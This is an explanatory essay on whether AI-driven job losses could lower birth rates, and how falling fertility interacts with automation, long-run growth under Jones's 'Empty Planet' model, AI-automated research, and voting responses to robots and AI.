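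Among 107 countries, a birth rate one point lower in 1950 was associated with about 26% more output per adult aged 20 to 70 by 2020, after adjusting for each country's output and its numbers of younger and older adults in 1970. Total output had no clear link with birth rates, so countries with fewer workers seem to have compensated by producing more per person.

The timing fits, because when the researchers tracked results year by year, they found no effect before the smaller generation turned 20. Output per adult then pulled ahead, by about 25% after 20 more years and 34% after 40.

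A similar comparison of 722 local labor markets in the United States used birth rates in 1940 and wages from 1960 to 2020, adjusted for changes in workers' age, sex, race and education. Wages were about 16% higher where the birth rate had been one point lower. The workforce shrank by about 7% after 30 years, compared with 16% in the comparison of countries, because differences in birth rates fade faster between American regions than between countries.

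### How a shortage could raise output

In Acemoglu and colleagues' explanation, a shortage of young workers makes it more profitable to automate the tasks they do. Let *s* be young workers' share of output. Suppose that 1% more automation lowers what one more young worker adds to output by *a*%, and lowers what further automation adds by *b*%. Then:

% change in output = *s* × (1 − *a*/*b*) × % change in young workers

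When *s* is 0.6, losing 10% of young workers cuts output by 6% if automation doesn't affect what they add, because *a* is then zero. Output falls by 3% if *a* is half of *b*, doesn't change if they are equal, and rises if *a* is larger.

The researchers checked whether technology had improved enough to explain their results. A workforce 16% smaller should reduce output by about 9.6%, since workers receive roughly 60% of output. But productivity, the part of output that the amount of labor and capital doesn't explain, was about 16% higher 30 years after the smaller generation began work. That is more than enough to offset the loss, although productivity measured this way can include things other than technology.

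Patents give more direct evidence. Where birth rates had been one point lower, the share of new patents for computing and information technology was about 10 percentage points higher across countries and 14 points higher across American regions. The share for automation also seemed to rise, but over 20 years the increase was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Patents show where people invent a technology, which may not be where firms use it.

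Low birth rates make a population both smaller and older. To separate these effects, Acemoglu and colleagues compared deaths in the Second World War across 31 countries. The soldiers who died were mostly young men, while the civilians were of all ages. Output per person in 1985 was about 9.5% higher for each 1% of the prewar population that died as soldiers and about 3.5% lower for each 1% that died as civilians, though the second result could be chance. The comparison suggests that a shortage of young workers matters more than a small population. But with so few countries, a handful that lost many soldiers and later grew fast for other reasons could produce the same pattern.

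### Robots in aging countries

There is firmer evidence that ageing affects which machines firms buy. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) studied robots in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. It measured ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. In countries ageing faster than most, the number of robots per 1,000 industrial workers rose from 0.87 to 5.05, compared with a rise from 0.40 to 1.90 in the others.

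Germany's ratio was due to rise by about 20 percentage points more than the American one. The estimated effect of this gap would be about three more robots per 1,000 industrial workers in Germany over the period, or half the actual difference between the two countries. Predicting aging from birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which robots can hardly have influenced, gave similar results.

"Demographics and Automation" finds that ageing increases the use of robots, and attributes this to a shortage of people young enough for physical factory work. Population growth made no difference to robot use once the paper allowed for the mix of ages. Ageing had no similar effect on imports of computers or of machines that workers operate by hand.

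This makes the study a weaker guide to generative AI. An older workforce runs short of welders before managers, so it gives firms more reason to buy robots than to automate offices. The later finding on computing patents points the other way, but these patents may cover programs that help office workers rather than replace them.

### How solid the link is

The economics blogger Noah Smith points out that the results on growth weaken as Acemoglu and colleagues account for more differences between places. The table shows the gain associated with a birth rate one point lower, in log points, with standard errors in parentheses. Log points are close to percentages when small (23 log points is 26%).

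| Comparison | Basic estimate | With all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Output per adult, countries, over 50 years | 23 (11) | 4 (12) |
| Output per adult, countries, two 25-year periods | 22 (5) | 11 (6) |
| Wages, US regions, over 60 years | 15 (4) | 7 (2) |
| Wages, US regions, two 30-year periods | 11 (2) | 8 (1) |

The controls include education, urbanization and world region. For American regions, they also include the shares of jobs in factories and farming. Over 50 years, the effect across countries almost disappears. If the differences researchers can measure explain this much of the result, those they can't, such as the quality of government, might explain the rest.

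Smith also objects to the conclusion that low birth rates did not reduce total output. The 50-year estimate is so imprecise that a birth rate one point lower could have been associated with total output anywhere from 25% lower to 30% higher.

The American results are more robust, but Smith doubts that birth rates caused them. Cities such as Boston and San Francisco had low birth rates in 1940 and later attracted talented people and technology firms from elsewhere. A firm can also invent a robot in Boston and use it in Gary, Indiana. Acemoglu and colleagues still find an effect of 9 log points when they compare each region with its own past. This comparison removes any advantage that stayed constant, but not one that began after 1970, when talented workers increasingly gathered in a few cities.

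Maestas, Mullen and Powell found that ageing slowed economic growth across American states between 1980 and 2010. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that this result depends on the choice of controls and on whether Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC are included. Hayashi found that lower birth rates helped countries with fertility above replacement level but harmed those already below it. Acemoglu and colleagues consider that result fragile too.

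Even if the past results are right, they come from countries where fertility was mostly much higher than it is now. According to Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, a population averaging 1.56 children per woman shrinks to about 40% of its original size after a century, while one averaging 0.75, close to South Korea's present rate, shrinks to 3.5%. Firms that coped with a slow decline might not cope with such a fast one, partly because they would also be losing customers.

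### Whether machines can make up for missing workers

Some researchers think low fertility need not make countries poorer, even without an automatic response from technology. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour*, the demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz argue that better education, higher employment and rising productivity can more than offset a fall in births. According to IIASA, their research institute, they want governments to adapt pensions and invest in education instead of trying to return births to replacement level. In *The Case for Gradual Population Decline*, Turner (2025) argues that rapid population growth in poor countries often leaves people without enough work and spreads investment in schools too thinly.

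The OECD is less optimistic. It accepts that AI can raise productivity but warns that AI is no "silver bullet" for a lack of workers, and that an ageing population requires more growth to pay for its rising needs. It wants countries to employ more young people, women and migrants.

Both views could be right about different kinds of work, because machines can replace missing factory workers more easily than missing caregivers.

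### If AI arrives whether or not workers are scarce

The past may also be a poor guide because firms no longer need a shortage of workers to automate. *Back to the Surplus*, a 2022 study of technology and unemployment, suggests that firms have automated without one before. It links faster automation in the United States after 1964 to rising labor costs. But when automation accelerated again in the 2000s, workers' share of national income was falling, so expensive labor was probably not the reason. Better technology or tax cuts for capital are more likely causes.

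Generative AI looks more like the second case. American firms adopted it while many graduates were looking for work, and a cheap chatbot can be worth buying even when applicants are plentiful. If AI becomes cheap enough, every firm that can use it will, and a smaller generation of workers will make almost no difference to adoption.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes the extreme version, in which machines gradually become able to do more tasks. While many tasks still require people, labor is scarce and earns more than capital. Beyond a certain point, so few tasks require people that some workers must compete directly with machines, and labor earns no more than capital. Firms can then replace a missing worker as easily as a missing machine, so low birth rates give them no special reason to automate.

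In this model, a country with fewer workers per unit of capital reaches that point later. Low birth rates could keep human work valuable for longer, as long as the country's capital doesn't shrink too. But if AI improves very quickly, the delay would be short.

MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026), a summary of Acemoglu and colleagues' results, also acknowledges that firms may respond differently in the age of AI. It cites China as a test of whether technology can keep up with a shrinking workforce, because China's working-age population may fall from a peak of 1 billion to about 300 million by 2100.

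### Filling vacancies or replacing workers

If a labour shortage does lead firms to automate, the effect on the loop depends on whether the machines only fill vacancies or also replace the remaining young workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues' equations imply that a shortage alone will not lead firms to automate so much that young workers end up worse off. In a version of the model that appears in their appendix, machines do a fraction *θ* of all tasks and people do the rest. *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the number of young workers. The company that develops the technology stops automating when

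(*K*/*θ*)^*β* − (*L*/(1 − *θ*))^*β* = a constant

where *β* is between 0 and 1. The first term depends on capital per automated task and the second on workers per remaining task. Young workers earn more when there are fewer of them per remaining task.

If *L* falls, the company automates more tasks, so *θ* rises. With a fixed amount of capital, capital per automated task (the first term) falls, so workers per remaining task (the second term) must fall too, which raises pay. If the company can instead obtain as much capital as it wants at a constant price, both terms return to their old values. For example, if 100 workers would have shared 50 tasks, 90 workers now share 45. There are still two workers per task, so they earn what they would have earned in a larger generation.

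Smith sees a contradiction in Acemoglu's work, because Acemoglu has argued elsewhere that robots lower wages, yet here automation makes up for a shortage of workers and wages rise. Acemoglu and Restrepo help to resolve this by distinguishing places that develop machines because their own workers are scarce from places that adopt the machines later, once they are available. In their model, wages and employment can fall only in the places that adopt later.

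The loop could therefore run from one country to another. Firms in South Korea might develop robots because few young Koreans want factory jobs, then sell them to countries with plenty of young workers. American robots similarly eliminated jobs in Mexican export plants. If the displaced workers had fewer children, low birth rates in one country would have lowered births in another.

The same could happen within a country. A program developed for a town that can't find bookkeepers will also work in a city where bookkeepers are looking for jobs.

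### Easterlin's opposite prediction

The economist Richard Easterlin expected small generations to have more children. People born when births are low face less competition for jobs and promotions, so they earn more than they expected while growing up. They can marry earlier and afford larger families. Their children then form a large generation, which faces more competition and has fewer children, and the cycle repeats. If Easterlin was right, a fall in births would partly correct itself about 25 years later.

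According to Works in Progress, births began to rise before the Second World War in the United States, Britain, Sweden and France. People born in the 1930s were still children then, so a shortage of young workers from that small Depression generation can't have started the baby boom, even though many parents in the postwar years belonged to it.

*Baby Busts and Baby Booms*, by Jones and Schoonbroodt, models another way a cycle can arise. Parents care about their children's welfare, and births fall in bad times. After a shock, births keep rising and falling as each generation reaches retirement. In the model, the Depression alone produces 38% to 63% of the actual fall in American births in the 1930s and 53% to 92% of the later boom.

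Recent experience shows little sign of such a correction. Acemoglu and colleagues found that countries with low birth rates tended to still have them decades later. Marois and Lutz report that fertility is now lower in more developed countries and does not recover at the highest levels of development. An Easterlin effect could still exist but be outweighed by other causes of falling births, such as changing priorities.

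Automation prompted by a shortage of workers may have weakened the tendency for small generations to earn more and so have more children. In the example with 90 workers and 45 tasks, machines replace the missing workers and remove the pay rise that a small generation would otherwise have received. The gains go to owners of capital and older skilled workers, few of whom will have more children. Wages are higher in American regions with low birth rates, but these figures are averages across all ages, so they don't show whether young workers earn more. Automation could therefore help to keep births low even if it displaces nobody.

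### Loop strength

Loop strength is the size of the further displacement that one unit of displacement causes after passing through births, the workforce and automation. It is the product of the effects at each step. Let *f* be the fraction by which births fall among displaced people, and *j* the number of other people displaced for each worker who is missing because of those lost births. Then:

loop strength = *f* × *j*

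Suppose AI displaces 10% of people of childbearing age and their births fall by 15%. Total births fall by 1.5%, and so eventually does the number of workers. If firms displace one other person for each missing worker, *j* is 1 and displacement rises by another 1.5 percentage points. Loop strength is 0.15. The additional displacement lowers births again, but the next round adds only 0.225 points, and the one after that about 0.03. The total approaches:

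10% × (1 + 0.15 + 0.15² + …) = 10% / (1 − 0.15) = 11.8%

If loop strength is between zero and one, each round is smaller than the last and the effects die out. At 0.5, the original 10% would grow to 20%. At 1, each generation would add another 10 points until everyone was displaced. If displaced people had more children instead, or if a smaller workforce led to fewer people being displaced, loop strength would be negative and later rounds would partly undo the first.

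With *f* at 0.15, loop strength reaches 1 only if firms displace nearly seven people for each missing worker. Scarcity seems very unlikely to cause that much displacement, because long before then firms would run out of vacancies and have unemployed people to hire.

Data on robots give a rough idea of the actual size of *j*. In OECD countries in 1990, there were about 45 people aged 56 or over for every 100 aged 21 to 55. The number of younger people would have to fall by 18% to raise this ratio by 10 points. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, a 10-point rise is associated with 1.6 more robots per 1,000 industrial workers. Even if each robot did the work of ten people, the robots would do 16 people's jobs, compared with roughly 150 missing workers. So *j* would be about 0.1 at most, and loop strength would be below 0.02. Software can spread faster than robots, but it would have to displace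 far more people per missing worker to make the loop strong.

In Yango's model, where better AI very slightly raises births, the loop would be even weaker and would run in the opposite direction.

### An illustration over three generations

The next table illustrates how job displacement could affect the number of births, but it is not a forecast. It starts from the American fertility rate of 1.57 and assumes that AI displaces the same share of people in every generation. The 15% fall in births is close to what Matysiak and her colleagues found for first births among Swedes who were out of work after leaving industries with robots. The 30% figure comes from doubling it.

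| People of childbearing age displaced | Fall in their births | Total fertility rate | Births after one generation, compared with today | Births after three generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.57 | 75% | 42% |
| 10% | 15% | 1.55 | 74% | 40% |
| 50% | 15% | 1.45 | 69% | 33% |
| 50% | 30% | 1.33 | 64% | 26% |

For the second row, 10% of 15% is 1.5%, so the fertility rate is 1.57 × 0.985, or 1.55. Dividing the unrounded rate by the replacement level of 2.1 shows that each generation is about 0.736 times the size of the one before. Over three generations, this compounds to 0.40.

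Most of the decline would happen without AI. At today's fertility rate, births fall by 58% in three generations, or about 90 years. If AI displaces a tenth of young adults, the last generation is about 4% smaller than it would otherwise be. If AI displaces half of them, it is 21% smaller, or 39% smaller if displaced adults have 30% fewer children.

The loop adds little in the milder cases. If one person were displaced for each missing worker, the fertility rate in the second row would eventually be 1.54 instead of 1.55. In the last row, a loop strength of 0.3 would raise displacement from 50% to 71% and lower fertility from 1.33 to 1.23. A large effect therefore requires both mass displacement and a strong response at every later step.

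The calculation leaves out migration, which could replace many of the missing workers, and assumes that displaced people never have the children they postponed. It also keeps replacement level at 2.1 and treats all displaced people alike, although job losses have affected births differently for men and women. If half of all young adults were out of work, those who still had jobs might have fewer children too, which would make the fall in births larger than the table shows.

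### Twenty years is a long time for AI

A fall in births in 2026 would not shrink the workforce until about 2046. The labour shortages that firms face before then come from births that fell for reasons other than AI. *Can we sustain progress and convergence in an ageing world* projects that high- and middle-income countries will have 209 million fewer people of working age in 2050 than at the peak in 2027, a decline of more than 9%, or about 0.4% a year. By contrast, in the American payroll records, employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% in less than four years.

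Firms may not wait the full 20 years to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that expected aging between 2015 and 2025 affected robot use as much as the aging that had already happened. A robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm that buys one has to think about how many workers it can hire later. But a firm can subscribe to an AI program by the month, so it has less reason to prepare for a shortage.

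By the 2040s, AI may have changed so much that a somewhat smaller generation hardly affects how firms use it. AI could also have stopped displacing people if new kinds of work have appeared.

### How to tell whether the loop has closed

Researchers will soon be able to test whether a shortage of young people leads firms to use more AI. American births began to fall after 2007, and the first smaller cohort will turn 20 in 2028. Economists could compare regions that had similar industries before generative AI but where births fell by different amounts. They would need to count people by where they were born instead of where they live now, because young adults move to places with jobs.

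If firms adopt AI equally fast in both groups of regions, birth rates have little influence on adoption and the loop fails at that step. If they adopt it faster where young people are scarce, the next thing to check is the share of young people who have jobs, since the number employed will fall anyway as there are fewer of them. A steady or rising share, with higher pay, would mean that AI was filling vacancies, while a falling share would mean that it was displacing young people who could have done the work.

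Even that would establish only half of the loop, because AI did not cause the fall in births after 2007. To show the whole loop, researchers would have to find that people displaced by AI in the 2020s ended up with fewer children, that their areas therefore had fewer young workers in the late 2040s, and that firms there then displaced more people than similar firms elsewhere.

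## Whether population size will still matter for long-run growth

If job losses lowered births for several generations, the world would eventually have fewer scientists, engineers and inventors as well as fewer workers. In most economic models, living standards rise in the long run because of new ideas. Unlike a machine, which only one firm can use at a time, a chemical formula can be used by every firm in the world, so a person who finds a useful idea can make billions of others slightly richer.

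### Jones's empty planet

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asked what happens in these models when the population shrinks. One version rests on a single equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *θLA*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. *L* is the number of people, who all have some chance of finding new ideas, and *θ* is how productive they are at it. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and case studies that Jones cites put it at about 3. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, *θL*/*A*^*β*. If *β* is 3 and *A* doubles, *A*^*β* rises eightfold, so it takes eight times as many people to keep technology growing at the same rate.

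Suppose *L* shrinks at a yearly rate *η*. Let *g* be today's growth rate of technology and *A*₀ its present level. Adding up all the progress between now and year *t* gives:

*A*/*A*₀ = [1 + (*βg*/*η*)(1 − e^(−*ηt*))]^(1/*β*)

The term e^(−*ηt*) is the fraction of the population that remains, and it approaches zero. Technology therefore never rises above (1 + *βg*/*η*)^(1/*β*) times its present level. If *β* is 3 and *g* and *η* are both 1%, this limit is the cube root of 4, or about 1.59.

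Income per person rises in step with technology in this version, so it would level off at 59% above today's level. If income grew at a steady 1% a year instead, it would get that high in 46 years. It levels off because a population that shrinks by 1% a year forever does only as much research in total as today's population would do in a century. A population of constant size would face no limit, although its progress would keep slowing.

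Jones calls this combination of stagnant incomes and a vanishing population the "Empty Planet" result. With another plausible set of values, incomes end up about 90% above today's. They would reach 2.7 times today's level if ideas never got harder to find.

The next table applies the formula over three generations to the displacement scenarios from the earlier illustration. It assumes that every country that produces ideas has the American fertility rate, that a generation lasts 30 years, and that the decline starts now.

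| People of childbearing age displaced | Fall in their births | Yearly population decline | Limit on technology (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.97% | 1.60 |
| 10% | 15% | 1.02% | 1.58 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.23% | 1.51 |
| 50% | 30% | 1.51% | 1.44 |

Even in the last row, displacement lowers the limit by only 10%. The limit exists because fertility is below replacement, with or without AI.

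### Why the past looks different

Jones's result can hold even though Acemoglu and colleagues found that countries with low birth rates later produced at least as much per adult as others. A country can use ideas from everywhere else, so its own birth rate hardly limits its technology. But that no longer helps if the populations of all the countries that produce ideas are shrinking at once.

The number of researchers could also hold up for a while as the population falls. China and India could train many more scientists than they do now, which might offset decades of population decline, but the share of people doing research can't rise forever.

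Jones also asks whether governments could avoid the limit by encouraging births. Parents don't consider that their child's ideas may benefit strangers, so they may have fewer children than would be best for everyone. A government could correct this only if it acted early enough. Once the population is small compared with the stock of knowledge, another person adds so little to that stock that even a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would no longer choose enough births to reverse the decline.

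### If AI can replace researchers

Jones names AI as one way the world could escape this outcome. The simplest way to include AI is to replace *L* with *L* + *M*, where *M* is the number of people it would take to do the research AI does. If *M* stayed constant while the population disappeared, research would never stop and technology would have no upper limit. But to keep technology growing at 1% a year with *β* at 3, *M* would have to grow by 3% a year.

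*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing over 500 times as fast as the human total. It predicts that once AI can match human researchers, the world will make a century of technological progress in under ten years. A fall in births would then make almost no difference to the supply of ideas.

AI could also speed up its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens once AI does all the research that improves AI. Each advance makes the AI research workforce larger or better, but also makes the next advance harder to find. Progress accelerates if the first effect is stronger, meaning the ratio of the first to the second exceeds 1. A study of three areas of AI research found ratios between 1.2 and 1.9. If the ratio stayed that high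 and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

A shortage of computing power could slow research, because researchers have to run experiments to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data from four leading AI companies to estimate whether more research labor can make up for less computing power. In the paper's main model, more labor can, but this result could change if only experiments as large as the biggest training runs are informative.

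These studies are about software, where an AI system can test a change quickly, whereas a drug trial still takes years. Some fields may also have few good ideas left to find. In GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, the economist Benjamin Jones compares AI to better fishermen, who catch little if the pond is running out of fish.

### If some research still needs people

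In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) stresses that a computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which hypothesis is worth testing. He calls steps like this decision "weak links" because they hold back everything that depends on them.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build weak links into a model of the whole economy. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which means that doing more of one task hardly makes up for doing less of another. They calculate that if AI could do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they value at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth.

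The same equations can describe research. Suppose all research tasks are equally important, AI does a fraction *s* of them in unlimited amounts, and people move to the remaining tasks. This multiplies research effort by (1/(1 − *s*))^(1/0.7), where 0.7 is 1 minus the elasticity. The table shows how the limit of 1.59 changes if AI reaches each share now and never exceeds it.

| Share of research tasks AI does | Research effort (today = 1) | Limit on technology (today = 1) |
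|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.59 |
| 26% | 1.5 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 2.09 |
| 95% | 72 | 6.0 |
| All | Unlimited | None |

AI that did 95% of research would make people several times richer, but progress would still stop eventually, because the number of people available for the other 5% would keep falling. The gains would be smaller if AI pushed researchers out of research altogether. In the 50% row, effort would then rise only by a factor of 1.35, and the limit would be 1.71.

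In reality AI's share would probably keep rising. Jones and Tonetti model this by letting new ideas lead to more automation, including automation of research, which in turn produces more ideas. In their central case, people do an ever smaller share of tasks but never quite none. If *n* is the growth rate of the population, income per person eventually grows at the rate

Φ*n*/(1 − Φ)

where Φ measures the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation. When they base the model on American business as a whole, Φ is 0.95, so each percentage point of population growth eventually adds 19 points to economic growth. In Jones's equation without AI, it adds only a third of a point. Automation that falls just short of sustaining itself could therefore make population growth matter more than it does now. This would take a very long time to show, because economic growth in the simulation is still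 only 2.5% a year in 2075.

If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating even with a constant population. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, Φ is about 2, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. In both simulations the population grows by 1% a year, so they don't show how much of the feedback would remain if the population shrank.

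### How much research AI does now

The best measurements come from AI companies. In March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work largely on its own, with only broad human oversight. By August the figure was 26%, according to company data cited by Chan and colleagues. If AI did 26% of all research worldwide, the limit in the table would be 1.78. But Anthropic is one company in a field that is unusually easy to automate, since nearly all the work is done on computers. Even in that field, OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

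Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or computers. This would require a one-point rise in an index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that, since coding agents arrived, a one-point rise has made AI research about 9% more productive, and that the effect is growing.

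Economists have a historical reason to expect slow change. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), which summarizes Jones's work, points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and that neither electricity nor the computer changed that rate for long. But those inventions left most research tasks to people, so we can't infer from them what would happen if a machine did nearly all of those tasks.

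*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the dispute to economists taking weak links more seriously than AI researchers do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasts, likewise found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve.

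A child born in 2026 probably won't start a research career before about 2050. If AI can take over nearly all research, it will probably have done so by then, and few discoveries will be lost because job displacement reduced births in the 2020s. Otherwise, those lost births will matter, and their effect will grow as the population shrinks.

### What people add besides research

A smaller population could be a loss even if AI made every discovery. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue in their 2025 book *After the Spike* that people benefit from what others want as well as from what others invent. Many products exist only because enough people want them to cover the cost of developing them. If a treatment costs $1 billion to develop and a million people need it, each has to pay $1,000 to cover that cost. With half as many patients, each has to pay $2,000, and companies may not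 develop the treatment. AI could offset this by making development cheaper. If it halved the cost, each patient's share would return to $1,000.

Liang, who expects AI to make children more expensive, also argues in his book *The Demographics of Innovation* that a large population helps a country innovate because it provides more talented people, a bigger home market and larger cities where specialists can meet. He worries about aging too, since older managers who stay in senior posts leave younger people fewer chances to gain the experience they need to start companies. If AI replaces researchers, the number of talented people will matter less. The size of the home market also matters less for companies that sell abroad, as those in small, inventive countries such as Switzerland do.

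Geruso and Spears also argue that a good life is valuable in itself, which would be true however much research AI did. By that standard, displacement could do much more harm than the limit on technology suggests. At the American fertility rate, all future years of human life would total about 103 years' worth of today's population. In the last row of the displacement table, the total would be 66, or 36% lower, while the limit on income is 10% lower. Some philosophers would count only the lower income as a loss, because people who are never born can't be deprived of anything.

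All of these calculations extend present trends for centuries. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner says he thinks this is close to impossible, because nobody can predict any social trend, including births, once AI dominates the economy. He imagines a future in which robots do almost all work and most people live like billionaires. People might have so much entertainment that they want even fewer children, or large families might become what gives their lives meaning. Sumner says he has "absolutely no idea" what fertility would be in such a world.

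His argument is a reason not to be confident either that the planet will empty or that AI will prevent it. On public debt, Sumner similarly thinks governments should not plan on AI making everyone rich.

### Whether high-fertility groups will reverse the decline

Population decline might also end without help from AI. People from large families tend to have more children than average, and they make up a growing share of each generation. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019), Jason Collins and Lionel Page added this tendency to the UN's projections. In their version, fertility in rich countries rises instead of settling at a low level, and world population ends up larger than the UN projected.

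Samuel Arenberg and co-authors, including Geruso and Spears, replied in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022). They point out that many children of large families go on to have small ones. Birth rates are also falling within high-fertility groups, and some could drop below replacement.

How many children have to stay depends on the group's fertility. Let *F* be the number of children per woman and *r* the share of children who remain in the group and have equally large families. If nobody joins from outside, each generation is *Fr*/2.1 times the size of the one before, so the group grows only if

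*r* > 2.1/*F*

Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades, according to research that Jones cites. At seven, a group grows if more than 30% of its children stay in it. At 3.5, more than 60% have to stay, and at 2.1 or below the group shrinks even if everyone stays.

Suppose 1% of a population belongs to a group with seven children per woman, while everyone else, including people who leave the group, has 1.57. If the group keeps 60% of its children, it doubles every generation. The whole population still shrinks for three generations, to 57% of its present size, then grows and passes its present size in the sixth. If the group keeps only 25%, it shrinks too, and after six generations the population is down to 22% of its present size. Collins and Page could be right about the mechanism but wrong about the outcome if too many children leave or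 if fertility in these groups keeps falling.

The economist Robin Hanson expects insular religious groups such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox to grow until they replace today's mainstream culture. Their separation from the rest of society helps them keep their birth rates high and their children in the group. But he expects innovation to slow dramatically in the meantime. In Jones's model, a growing population restores economic growth only if the additional people produce ideas. The Amish may produce few, since they usually leave school after eighth grade.

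AI could affect how many children stay in the community. If it eliminates many of the jobs that young people would leave for, more may stay. If it makes life outside richer and easier, more may leave, and even a group with seven children per woman could keep less than the 30% it needs.

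## What fewer jobs and fewer births could do to political stability

Falling births take decades to affect an economy, but people who lose their jobs can help vote out the government at the next election. Economists and political scientists have measured how automation affects votes. Its effects on unrest, pensions and governments' willingness to spend on their citizens are still mostly conjecture, based on simple arithmetic and evidence from other settings.

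### Robots and the 2016 American election

*Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) examines how the Republican vote changed between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 American counties where industries had added different numbers of robots. It uses a shift-share design based on each area's industries in 1980, adjusts for education, race, Chinese imports and other factors, and compares counties only within the same state. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers added 1.3 percentage points to the Republican share of the two-party vote. The average county gained 0.82 robots per 1,000 workers, which would account for about 1.1 points of the 5.9-point rise in its Republican share.

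The three economists then calculated what would have happened if the number of robots had hardly grown before the election. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and the presidency. But this result depends on Pennsylvania, where her predicted lead is 0.01% of the vote. If the true effect of robots were only a few percent smaller than estimated, Donald Trump would have kept the state and won. The estimate is too imprecise to rule that out, because its standard error is 29% of its size. Without the 1980 data, the estimated effect falls from 1.3 points to 0.5, which would have changed the result only in Michigan. Robots probably helped Trump, but the evidence is too imprecise to show that they decided the election.

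Voters may care about their prospects as well as their present jobs. *Career Values for Labor Markets* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) used the online resumes of more than 18 million Americans to estimate each occupation's "career value", which is what a worker can expect to earn over time in that occupation and the jobs it usually leads to. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered career values by about 1.5%, or $3,360. Men lost about one and a half times as much as women, mainly because they became less likely to move into better-paid occupations.

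To measure the effect on votes, Petrova and colleagues predicted each area's career values from the same occupations in states more than 100 miles away. A rise in career value of one standard deviation, about $15,000, lowered Trump's 2016 vote share by 0.67 points. These figures imply that one more robot per 1,000 workers raised his share by about 0.15 points through worse career prospects. If the estimate of 1.3 points is right, most of the effect must have come from something other than career prospects.

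Career prospects may matter more with AI, because American firms have so far hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to it but hardly changed their pay.

### The radical right in Europe

Radical-right parties combine ethnic nationalism with hostility to the political establishment, according to *The Costs of Austerity*, a study of emigration from Central and Eastern Europe. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) tested whether the adoption of industrial robots had increased votes for these parties in Western Europe.

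For each person, they estimated which occupations someone with the same characteristics, in the same region, would probably have had before robots spread. Looking only at current jobs would have missed people whom robots had already pushed out. They combined this estimate with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. Their measure therefore covers young people who never got the factory job they might have had a generation earlier.

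Support for the radical right was 3.5 percentage points higher among people at the 75th percentile of exposure than among those at the 25th, according to Bocconi University. That gap is large relative to average support, which was about 5%. The result held when the researchers adjusted for hostility to immigrants and worries about status.

Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, describes a study of 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. Exposure to automation raised support for the radical right and, to a lesser extent, the radical left. Exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy. Piero Stanig told Dolan that economic distress is one of several causes of the radical right's success. He suspects that workers turned right partly because unions had declined.

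### Why AI may affect votes differently

AI threatens a different group of voters than factory job losses did. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that American Democrats work in occupations more exposed to AI than Republicans do. In late 2025, 27.8% of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. That gap disappears among people with similar education, industries and occupations. An AI shock to office work would therefore fall more heavily on people who have tended to vote left, and it isn't clear that they would respond as factory workers did.

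The first evidence from an election seems to contradict the robot studies. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much demand for workers with AI skills had tightened the job market in each American county. A rise of one standard deviation in this measure, or about a 0.1% increase in the share of AI vacancies, raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points between 2020 and 2024.

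But they studied jobs that AI created, so their results don't show how people would vote if AI took their jobs. They think moderates rewarded the party in power for a better local economy, while the new jobs attracted graduates, who lean left. Joe Biden was president at the time, so moderates might have rewarded Republicans instead if a Republican had been in office. The effect is also surprisingly large for such a small change in vacancies.

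Fear of AI doesn't yet seem to be winning votes for populists. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a study supported by Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Those who thought AI was likely to take their job were no more likely than others to plan to vote for a populist or right-wing party, after adjusting for income, education and other differences. In an earlier British experiment with 1,041 people, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) found that trying generative AI moved participants slightly to the left and made them more supportive of social spending, though they did not feel their own jobs were at greater risk.

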